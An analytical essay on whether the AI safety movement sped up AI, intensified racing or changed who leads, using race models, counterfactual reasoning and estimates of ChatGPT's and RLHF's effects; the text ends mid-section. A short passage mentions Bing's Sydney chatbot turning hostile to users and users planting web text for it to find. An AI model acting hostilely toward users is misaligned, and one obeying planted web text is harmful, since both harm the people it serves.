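# Did AI Safety Efforts Hasten AI, Intensify the Race or Change Who Leads?

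## Three effects behind the word "acceleration"

The AI safety movement is a loose community of researchers, funders, advocates and company founders who act because they fear catastrophe from advanced AI. Its history overlaps with that of the AI industry. In *The end is nigh*, Alton credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take the idea of superintelligent AI seriously, with helping to introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start that company. DeepMind, OpenAI and their younger rival Anthropic are now frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that build models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

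Critics say that members of the AI safety movement gave the leading companies ideas, people, money and a moral motive, and so made the race they feared start earlier, move faster and become fiercer than it would have otherwise.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes a recent version of the charge. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026. One sentence of the letter accuses Anthropic of speeding up the AI race by pushing the frontier itself, by helping China through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Eight days earlier, the Center for AI Safety had announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it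 was joining the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, who accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first".

"Acceleration" in these complaints covers three effects. The date effect of an action is how much earlier or later transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives because of it. The pressure effect is how much the action changes developers' incentive to trade safety for speed. The leadership effect is how the action changes which developer is ahead when someone builds the most dangerous systems. Each effect is a comparison with what would have happened without the action.

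The three effects have no common unit, which is one reason people talk past each other. A date effect is measured in months. A leadership effect is a change in the odds that the leading developer is a careful one, meaning one that will accept more delay or cost than its rivals to lower the risk of catastrophe. Pressure has no natural unit. The usual stand-in is lead time, the number of months a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, because a developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months without losing its lead, which a developer two weeks ahead can't do.

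In Zarkesh's sentence, pushing the frontier is mainly a claim about the date, and pressing OpenAI and Google is a claim about pressure. Speeding up Chinese developers could be a claim about either or, if it went far enough, about leadership. Zarkesh grants that Anthropic began with an argument about leadership. Its founders believed the world would be better off if the people building the technology understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

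### How the effects come apart

Suppose a safety researcher publishes a better training method ten years before anyone could build a dangerous system, and every developer adopts it. Transformative AI arrives some months sooner, but the rivalry is unchanged because developers are no closer to one another by the final stage than they would have been.

Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead, then discovers near the end of development that a rival is only two weeks behind. It skips its last three weeks of safety tests. Finishing three weeks sooner barely changes forecasts that span years, but those tests might have found a flaw. Nearly all the harm in this case comes from competitive pressure.

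The leader can change without either of the other effects. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and a group of senior researchers leaves the leader for its rival. The two developers swap places, but the gap is still three months and the arrival date is the same. Whether the swap matters depends on which developer is more careful. The heads of AI companies say they are bringing about this kind of change. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sums up their excuse as saying that they can't stop the train, but they can race more safely than the competition. In the terms used here, they claim a good leadership effect and a date effect of zero. Soares has no confident answer on whether that would make the work moral, but he insists that anyone who takes it on also takes on a duty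 to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

Real actions are rarely this clean, and one link between the effects matters a great deal. Pressure also brings the date forward. A developer that fears a rival hires faster, buys more computing power and cuts its testing short, and all of that makes transformative AI arrive sooner. So a product launch with no technical novelty in it can still have a date effect, by way of the fright it gives to competitors. The two need separate accounts all the same, because the lost months are only part of what pressure costs. The other part is the lost willingness to stop when something looks wrong, and that loss would remain even if the calendar had not moved at all. (Whoever adds the accounts together has to avoid entering the same months in both.)

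### From race models to the question of openness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled pressure formally before much had been written about it. Its model of an AI race doesn't include time. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

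If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) wherever μ is smaller than *en*. With μ and *e* both set to 1, that probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity *e* removes the danger for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

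More information also raises the risk of disaster. If every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and it keeps a safety level of only its margin over the runner-up divided by *e*. For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the average margin is a third, so the probability of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, even though no team has joined or become more hostile.

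Those percentages follow from the model's settings and are not useful as forecasts. The model is useful because it isolates the effect of pressure. It determines the order in which teams finish but not the date, and it gives all the teams the same preferences, so none of them is a careful developer in the sense above. In the model, pressure alone is enough to move the risk from nothing to very high. The model also helps classify another of Zarkesh's complaints, that Anthropic's hawkish view of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation. A company could hamper cooperation in this way without training an AI model, and in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues it would be raising *e*.

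Bostrom put the date back in a few years later. In 2017 Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether AI developers should publish their code and findings, and he kept apart two ways in which publishing might matter in the long run. It might speed AI up, and it might make the race closer. (He also considered a route through wider outside engagement, which could help safety work.)

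He thought a little more openness would change the speed of AI progress only modestly, so he ranked the effects of that change as relatively weak, whether good or bad. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. It also brings the benefits sooner, which matters a lot to anyone who gives priority to people now alive, since almost 1% of them die each year, and it might prevent dangers from other technologies.

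Bostrom worried more about the closer race. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, and more of them end up near the front. He imagines a safety method that can be finished only after the rest of the system works, and that takes six more months. A developer with a long lead can take the six months. In a tight race, a developer that does so loses its lead, and perhaps its influence over what follows, to "some other less careful developer". The same goes for a safety method that makes the system run a hundred times slower. Pressure then becomes a leadership effect, because careful developers lose the lead when they take these precautions.

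Bostrom also saw that openness today may speed up AI development without making the race closer in its final stage. If the dangerous stage is far off, whatever a developer publishes now would probably have spread everywhere by then even if it had been kept secret. Developers could therefore be open early and closed late. But he noted that a policy a developer can reverse doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and such a commitment was one of the main attractions of openness.

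### Stein-Perlman's list

By the early 2020s the argument had moved from openness to whether anyone should try to slow AI down. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collects the reasons people gave for not trying, some of which imply that faster is safer. Fast work now might make later progress smoother, or use up gains that would otherwise arrive in a rush at the end. Or safety work might be worth most just before dangerous systems appear, in which case the best plan is to get close quickly and then stop. All of these are open to doubt (the last relies on developers actually stopping), but they can't all be answered by saying that later is better, because they concern how much time there is at each stage as well as how much there is in total.

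In a series of posts in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman listed 22 variables that an attempt to slow AI might affect, from coordination between developers to relations between China and the West. He argued that these side effects are sometimes more important than the slowing itself. Four of the variables are the most relevant here.

One of Stein-Perlman's entries is that slower progress would be good, all else equal. This is the date effect, with the judgment that later is better. He keeps a separate entry for time near the end, which he calls "crunch time", when powerful models exist, the situation is clearer, and governments and companies are readier to act. A related but more precisely defined term is the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts. Stein-Perlman thinks a month near the end is worth more than a month now. How much more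 depends on what people do with it and on the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet.

The entry is separate because an action can lengthen the total time while shortening the time near the end. In his example, a developer would multiply its training compute by ten every year, but a rule limits it to doubling. After two years it has 4 times its starting compute instead of about 100 times. This unused room to grow is called an overhang. If the rule then lapses and the developer can get the chips, its compute will grow much faster than tenfold a year until it has made up most of the difference. Dangerous AI still comes later than it would have without the rule, but the last stretch before it is shorter and progress during it is faster.

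Another entry, a warning against slowing the safer labs more than the others, concerns the leadership effect. Stein-Perlman thinks a safer lab could still cause a catastrophe, but is more likely to slow down near the end, deploy cautiously and take on the extra burden of making a particular system safe, which he calls the alignment tax.

The remaining effect is on the number of labs near the frontier and the gaps between them. He calls a world with more such labs and shorter leads more "multipolar", and he thinks it is worse. Some rules produce it by accident. A cap on computing power, for example, holds back only the developers large enough to reach it, which lets the others narrow the gap.

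That last entry is close to the pressure effect but not identical to it, because pressure is about incentives and a count of labs is a proxy for them. Stein-Perlman himself called racing between labs poorly understood. In the 2013 model, adding teams can even lower the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take chances, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. It would be rash to base policy on this case, but it is a reason not to infer the pressure effect directly from the number of companies.

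### Four ways of slowing down

Later in 2023 Stein-Perlman applied his variables to some scenarios and judged each one. Four of them illustrate the three effects. All four delay dangerous AI, but he thought two were great and two were bad.

He began with a magical slowdown that affects all dangerous AI equally. He calls this great because it delays the danger and lengthens the time near the end, with negligible downside. The date effect decides this verdict only because nothing else changes. No developer gains on another, so pressure and leadership stay the same. People who argue that slower is plainly better often have something like this in mind, but nobody has a way to bring it about.

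If a single careful leading lab slows down now, on its own, the verdict is bad. The delay is slight because others carry on. The lab becomes irrelevant, less careful developers build the critical systems, and the lab can no longer use its position to gain time at the end. The harm from changing who leads far outweighs the small benefit of the delay. Careful developers use the same reasoning to explain why they must keep up.

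Stein-Perlman's verdict depends on two premises. The first is that the lab is more careful than whoever would replace it. In 2023 he thought the leading labs (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and possibly Anthropic) were "luckily safety-conscious". *The MisAnthropic Statement* denies that this is true of Anthropic, and if it is right, most of the case against Anthropic slowing down alone fails. The second premise is that rivals would carry on as before. A reader of the post objected that if a leading lab shut itself down for safety reasons, it would send a costly and believable signal, and might shift politics far more than timelines. The same reader doubted that others would always have filled the gap, and suggested that without OpenAI's push on language models, the field might have neglected them for years. The verdict leaves out the political response, which could well be the larger part of the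 effect, though nobody can predict which way it would go.

The verdict is also bad if all the leading labs agree to slow down together now. This is more surprising, because none of them loses ground to the others and the date does move back. But they lose their joint lead over everyone behind them. When the dangerous stage arrives, the followers are close behind, and a further pause would mean dropping out of the front group and taking their safety practices with them. The damage starts as pressure, in the form of lost lead time, and becomes a loss of leadership only if the careful labs try to pause again.

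He calls the same agreement among the same labs "great" if they make it near the end. They still give up lead time, but they do so when a month allows the most safety work, and they don't need to save that time for a later, more important pause. Ideally, he wrote, they would hold back until waiting had become as risky as going ahead. As with uniform slowing, the verdict depends on the date effect, but here the delay is small and comes at the right time. The agreement also keeps the labs from undercutting each other while it lasts.

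The good and bad versions of a joint slowdown therefore differ only in timing, but "near the end" has no agreed definition. When another reader asked for criteria that would show when crunch time had begun, Stein-Perlman answered in a footnote that it had not begun in 2023 and that he expected to see it coming about a year ahead, from systems with nearly dangerous capabilities. By November 2026, several labs had publicly argued for pacing the frontier, and Zarkesh called deciding how to do so the highest-stakes negotiation so far. If that is near enough to the end, an agreement Stein-Perlman would have considered bad in 2023 is now one of the kind he called great.

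## Choosing the action to judge and the world to compare it with

Stein-Perlman's judgment that it would be bad for a careful lab to slow down alone relied on a guess about what other labs would do in the meantime. Every estimate of how safety efforts affected AI's timing, the pressure to race or who leads contains a similar guess. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the usual formula for an agent's counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world minus the value of the world without that agent. The formula doesn't specify how much to remove from the world or what would happen instead. People who disagree about acceleration have often made different assumptions about these two things before considering any evidence.

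### How much to take away

Critics blame actions of four sizes for accelerating AI. The smallest is a single research programme, such as OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A product release, such as OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, is larger because it draws on several programmes. The third is the work of a whole company, which includes many releases. The largest is the work of the whole safety movement, which supplied people, money and ideas to several companies.

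Estimating the effects of small actions separately and adding them up can give a total that is far too low. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first copy does 10 million units of damage, and the others add none. If any one person had held back, the other nine would still have gone ahead, so each person's counterfactual impact is zero, and so is the sum. But if all ten had held back, there would have been no damage.

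RLHF may be a case like this. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, thinks others would have developed it eventually. He thinks John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. A critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. If the critic is right, Schulman counts as a replacement when we judge Christiano's programme but not when we judge the whole AI safety movement, because without the movement he might not have worked on RLHF either. The programme could therefore have had a small effect even if the movement had a large one.

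The sum can also be too high. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project would fail without both donors, so each is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units, and the sum is 30. Similarly, if ChatGPT's success required a strong underlying model, training for conversation and a free website, three teams could each take credit, or blame, for the whole effect. Some actions also include others, so adding the months attributed to RLHF, ChatGPT and OpenAI counts some of them three times.

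Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each participant's share is the amount they add when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. The shares always add up to the total. Each of the ten copiers gets 1 million units of damage, and each donor gets 7.5 units of good.

This is a reasonable way to divide blame for a past event, but it can mislead anyone deciding what to do next. Suppose a funder can pay for either a project worth 3 units that another funder would pay for anyway, or a project worth 1 unit that nobody else will fund. Paying for the first has a Shapley value of 1.5 and paying for the second has a Shapley value of 1, yet the second choice does more good because the first project will be funded regardless. An engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic therefore needs the counterfactual difference between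 joining and not joining. A historian asking what the movement did also needs a counterfactual, but has to compare the actual world with one in which the whole movement is absent.

### What fills the gap

Suppose a careful developer publishes a training method that makes the whole field's progress 2% faster, at a time when transformative AI would otherwise be ten years away. If nobody else would ever have found the method, publishing it brings transformative AI forward by about ten weeks. If another team would have found it 18 months later, publishing it brings the date forward by 11 days, because after those 18 months the field would have been moving at the faster speed anyway. If another team would have published it in the same week, the developer's publication doesn't change the date.

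When a product launch alarms rivals, its effect on pressure depends on what other companies would otherwise have launched. If nobody else would have launched a similar product, the launch caused all of the alarm, which may last into the dangerous stage. If another company would have done so a year later, rivals start hurrying a year earlier, but the launch may add little to the pressure in the dangerous stage if that stage is far off. If another company would have done so in the same month, rivals would have been alarmed anyway, and the launcher can affect pressure only through how it behaves, for example by boasting about its lead or offering to share safety tests.

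Proof that somebody else would soon have taken the same action may rule out an effect on when AI arrives, but the action could still have changed who leads. Clancy mentions in *How common is independent discovery?* that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone almost simultaneously. Without Bell, the telephone would have arrived at about the same time, but somebody else would probably have owned the patent. Similarly, when two labs are close to finding the same AI method, the one that finds it first could gain a lead if it can keep the method from the other.

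Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, built a strategy on this idea. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The strategy assumes that the companies will find money somewhere, so an investor can change only whose money it is. That change matters only if it affects what the company does. By that April 2023 interview, Tallinn thought the plan had failed, and he complained about people who were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public.

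### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano defends RLHF by comparing the actual world with one in which someone else does the work later. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at first, and that as it came to matter more it also became more "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to bring it about. He also expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up AI, and each extra researcher in a field adds less than the one before.

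Evidence from other sciences partly supports this defence. Clancy calculates from Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. In structural biology, Hill and Stein found that more than one team had independently solved the structures of 2.9% of proteins. If the chance that someone else publishes an abandoned idea is also 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. But ideas that look important in advance attract many more people. If the yearly chance is 10%, a figure Clancy uses as an illustration, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to go unpublished are therefore those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight.

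RLHF shares features of both cases. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so not many people were pursuing the idea. Many more would have pursued it once companies were trying to sell chatbots. Somebody would probably have developed RLHF anyway, but it is hard to say how much later.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues directly against Christiano's defence. It argues that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to reason step by step. According to Conjecture, for a few years hardly anyone knew of the technique outside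 a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on a language model. Labs began training models to do it only after it became widely known. If that history is right, a useful technique can go largely unnoticed for years, which weakens the assumption that "someone would have done it soon".

Conjecture also argued that small gains compound. Because AI capabilities grow roughly exponentially for a time, a slight push early on makes a large difference later and could bring lethal AI significantly closer. This part of the argument doesn't work as it stands, because the time saved stays the same even as the gap in capability widens. A reader of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* who had worked on alignment at DeepMind pointed out that on an exponential curve, the time saved is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. Suppose capability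 doubles every year and a discovery adds 1% today. The field would have gained that 1% in about five days, so every later milestone arrives about five days sooner, whether it is two years away or twenty.

The same is true of any curve on which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. It stops being true if the discovery also makes some other lasting change, such as persuading investors to put in more money every year from then on. If growth becomes 1% faster, a milestone ten years away arrives 36 days sooner and one twenty years away 72 days sooner. So Conjecture's worry about compounding has some merit for actions that permanently draw in money or talent, and much less for a technical result that merely arrives early.

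Conjecture also objected that if every alignment researcher excused their own small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. This is true of the movement as a whole, since a hundred separate five-day advances come to more than sixteen months. It is harder to turn into advice for one researcher, who controls only five of those days. The advice follows if one person's restraint leads others to hold back too, through example or an agreed rule, which may happen with a well-known researcher at a large lab but not with a student.

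Conjecture wanted the case for advancing AI to be overwhelming, not just plausible, because money and prestige reward anyone who finds a reason to do it and any group can go ahead without asking the others. The reader from DeepMind answered that social pressure mostly pushed alignment researchers towards safety work. Both could be right about their own surroundings. The demand for stronger proof is most persuasive when the people arguing for advancing AI also sell it.

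Christiano thought that replaceable work still has an effect. When another critic told him that RLHF must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, he replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. His reply raises a problem for people who defend safety work as replaceable. If somebody else would soon have done the harm, somebody else might soon have done the good as well, so replaceability reduces the benefit along with the harm. Christiano's answer is that the early years were worth more to safety researchers, who needed a working version of RLHF before they could study harder problems, than to companies, which had little use for it yet. That may be true, but replaceability alone doesn't show it, so it needs separate evidence.

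### A limit on the total

In the same dispute, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano objected partly to the method, writing that all the causes together have to account for 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%". Similar reasoning would give large effects to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and these effects could add up to far more than the total.

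He later corrected the check in his critic's favour, because the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but their effect sizes don't add up to the total swing. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of a swing. Suppose investment could easily have turned out $100 billion higher or lower. In billions of dollars, the variance is 100², or 10,000, and a cause that moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100. A hundred independent causes of that size therefore fit within the total. Their effects add up to $1,000 billion, but the typical swing is only $100 billion because some causes push investment up while others push it down.

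Even the corrected check limits large claims. With the same standard deviation, there is room for only four independent causes of $50 billion each, or one of $100 billion. But the causes in this story are not independent, since ChatGPT would not have existed without the models before it, so it makes more sense to check the chain as one cause and then divide up its effect. The standard deviation is also a judgment. Christiano tends to think that fundamentals drive technology, and he thinks his critic sees more chance in it. Anyone who believes that history could easily have gone differently will choose a larger standard deviation, which allows for larger individual effects.

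### Worlds that were never available

Some comparisons go wrong because the other world could not have existed. The essay *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* calls this a "fabricated option" and gives the example of laws against raising prices after a disaster. Supplying toilet paper costs more after a disaster, so when shops can't raise the price, usually nobody sells any. The law was a real option, but the outcome lawmakers imagined, in which shops go on selling toilet paper at the normal price, was fabricated.

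Critics of Anthropic use an unrealistic alternative if they compare the present with a world in which its founders did nothing and the rest of the industry stood still. The founders would have worked somewhere, possibly at OpenAI, and other labs would have kept building and might have behaved worse. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. A world without Anthropic would lack any such improvements as well as the extra competition.

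Defenders can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the date of AI's arrival is fixed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, describes the company's existence as a bet that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Soares attributed this excuse to the heads of AI companies. It compares Anthropic with another developer that would build powerful AI differently. But even if powerful AI was coming regardless, Anthropic could have made it come sooner. The assumption is also weaker for bigger actions. A single engineer can reasonably treat the pace of AI as fixed, but a frontier developer helps to set it, and a movement that contributed to several frontier developers has even less reason to treat it as fixed.

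Still, people at the time may not have considered every possible world. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* allows that there are often third paths, though somebody has to find or create them. Perhaps Anthropic's founders could have set up an institute to study other companies' models, or spent those years pressing governments for limits. Anyone who uses such a world as the comparison should be able to say who would have funded the work, whether the same researchers would have joined, and what OpenAI and Google would have been doing meanwhile.

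## Estimating how far an action moved the date

After picking an action and a realistic alternative to it, a critic of OpenAI or Anthropic still has to estimate how far the action moved the date. That means expressing the action as a share of whatever drives AI progress (money, researchers' time or computing power), then converting that share into days or months. People often do both in a sentence or two, which makes it hard to see why their answers differ.

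### From a share to a number of days

Suppose AI progress depends on a single input that grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, and transformative AI arrives when the input reaches some threshold. Without the action, the input after a time *t* is eᵍᵗ times today's level. An action that raises the input by a proportion *d*, and keeps it that much higher from then on, multiplies the whole curve by 1 + *d*. If the input would have reached the threshold at time *t*, it now gets there at an earlier time *s*, where

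(1 + *d*)eᵍˢ = eᵍᵗ.

Taking logarithms gives the time saved:

*t* − *s* = ln(1 + *d*)/*g*.

This is the time the input would have taken to grow by the same proportion without the action. If the input doubles every nine months, *g* is about 7.7% a month, so a lasting rise of 2% brings the date forward by about 8 days, and a lasting rise of 5% by about 19. The result doesn't depend on the distance to the threshold, but it depends heavily on the growth rate. If the input doubled only every two years, the same two rises would bring the date forward by 21 and 51 days.

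Increasing inputs by a given percentage does not speed up progress by the same percentage. A lasting 2% rise in investment brings the date forward by eight days, while making the whole field 2% faster for a decade brings it forward by ten weeks.

For a single researcher, it is often easier to guess the percentage by which they sped up progress and multiply it by how long the speedup lasted. Paul Christiano did this for his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His "wild" guess was that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which brought powerful AI forward by a few days. For example, 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, though not in the top ten, and thought it would be wrong to dismiss the effect as unimportant.

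The formula holds only if the rise lasts. Suppose progress depends on all the investment made so far, and an action adds 5% to investment for one year, after which spending returns to its old path. If transformative AI arrives at the end of that year, the extra money brings the date forward by about 12 days. If it arrives four years later, the date moves by only about seven hours, because the world is by then spending 40 times as much and takes only that long to invest the same extra amount. Few rises disappear so completely (a researcher who changes career during a boom may stay in the field), so the estimate depends heavily on how much of the rise lasts.

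The effect of extra money also depends on what it buys. Suppose research output is the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the computing power for their experiments. Hiring 5% more researchers without buying more chips then raises output by only 2.5%, and the time saved falls from 19 days to about 10.

The formula also assumes that *g* is fixed, which stops being reasonable when AI does much of the research and each better system helps to build the next. If an earlier head start means the world reaches self-accelerating AI two weeks sooner, it also reaches everything afterwards two weeks sooner, provided that all the causes of progress have moved forward together. But some of the head start disappears if chip factories keep to their old schedule. The formula also doesn't cover an action that permanently changes how quickly AI improves AI.

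### What the release of ChatGPT was worth

In early 2023 Christiano argued about these quantities with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka was the critic who compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He thought the launch had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

When Christiano asked how $10 billion fitted into the total, Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. About $100 billion would go to startups and other new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount, which he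 considered reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He said he would probably accept that $10 billion was a rise of 2–5%, measured against a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that such a rise would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. With a nine-month doubling time, the formula gives a similar result of 8 to 19 days for the same rise. Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI simply hadn't released ChatGPT. He added that the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth came from AI's own success, how quickly returns diminished and how much skilled people mattered.

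The total is open to question too. Another participant calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people, even after spending twice as much on equipment as on salaries. Those companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each, so the participant guessed that the major companies would invest nearer $50 billion between them. With a smaller total of $100 billion, the same $10 billion would mean that ChatGPT added 10%, and the formula would give 38 days. Habryka's broad definition of AI investment therefore made his $10 billion look less important, unless some of it was also going to businesses that a narrower definition would exclude.

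Habryka objected that this money would shorten timelines more than average AI investment, because he expected much of it to go directly towards AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications. He guessed that each dollar had three to five times the effect of an average one. (He had previously guessed a factor of ten between AGI research and applications, with huge uncertainty.) Multiplying a 2% rise by three and a 5% rise by five gives 6% and 25%, which the formula converts to about 3 to 13 weeks.

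Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he gave weight to less likely cases in which ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Such cases can raise the average a lot. For example, if there were a 90% chance that the launch saved two weeks and a 10% chance that it saved a year, the average would be seven weeks. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50%, when a UBS study estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

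Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far. He thought the launch had such an impact because language models were much better than people realised, and that GPT-4 would probably have shown this if ChatGPT hadn't. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT started the investment boom about 15 weeks early, and can't have brought transformative AI forward by more than that through investors' enthusiasm. The true figure would be much lower, because a lot of AI work was going ahead regardless of the boom. An effect near the top of Habryka's range therefore requires ChatGPT to have started a contest that GPT-4 would not have started. That possibility is a good reason to put the average above Christiano's range, but one to four weeks seems the better estimate of the most likely effect.

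Neither Habryka nor Christiano thought ChatGPT was the largest step. Habryka guessed that the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they helped train language models at all, not that they worked on RLHF. This gives critics more reason to focus on the early language models, but the safety movement shares responsibility for those with many others. One participant pointed out that language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to generate text had no connection to alignment.

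### Did RLHF make ChatGPT viable?

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. If he was right, a safety technique contributed heavily to one of the biggest commercial events in AI. But ChatGPT may have succeeded mainly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, in which case OpenAI's decision to release it is to blame.

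Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it much easier for ordinary people to try. He thought a version trained by supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations, would have had a very similar effect. Another participant expected that imitation and clever prompting would have excited journalists and investors just as much.

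Two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT allow a rough estimate of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. It used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT. In side-by-side tests that Christiano had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. Even that gap may overstate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have used better data for the newer model. But someone who had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that it was much better. Some of that improvement may have come from ChatGPT's ability to keep track of a longer conversation, which may not have depended on RLHF.

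Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile to some users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka considered the result commercially unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. But Sydney also kept repeating itself. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF, so Microsoft may just have trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find.

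Sydney is weak evidence that a chatbot needs RLHF, but it does show a problem with Christiano's side-by-side tests. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares how it behaves when people try to provoke it, and tests on ordinary tasks don't measure this. RLHF probably contributed less to ChatGPT's sudden popularity than the free website did. It probably mattered more in letting OpenAI keep ChatGPT open to millions of people, some of them hostile, without an embarrassment like Sydney.

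How much ChatGPT's effect depended on RLHF changes the estimate for RLHF much more than the estimate for ChatGPT. If RLHF was responsible for half of the launch's effect, it saved between a few days and two weeks on Christiano's figures, or four to eight weeks on Habryka's. If supervised learning would have worked nearly as well, RLHF saved almost no time, but the estimate for the launch stays the same.

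### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

Christiano and Habryka were discussing a period when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI was doing enough of it to change the pace. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR's researchers worked for 11 weeks, from August to October.

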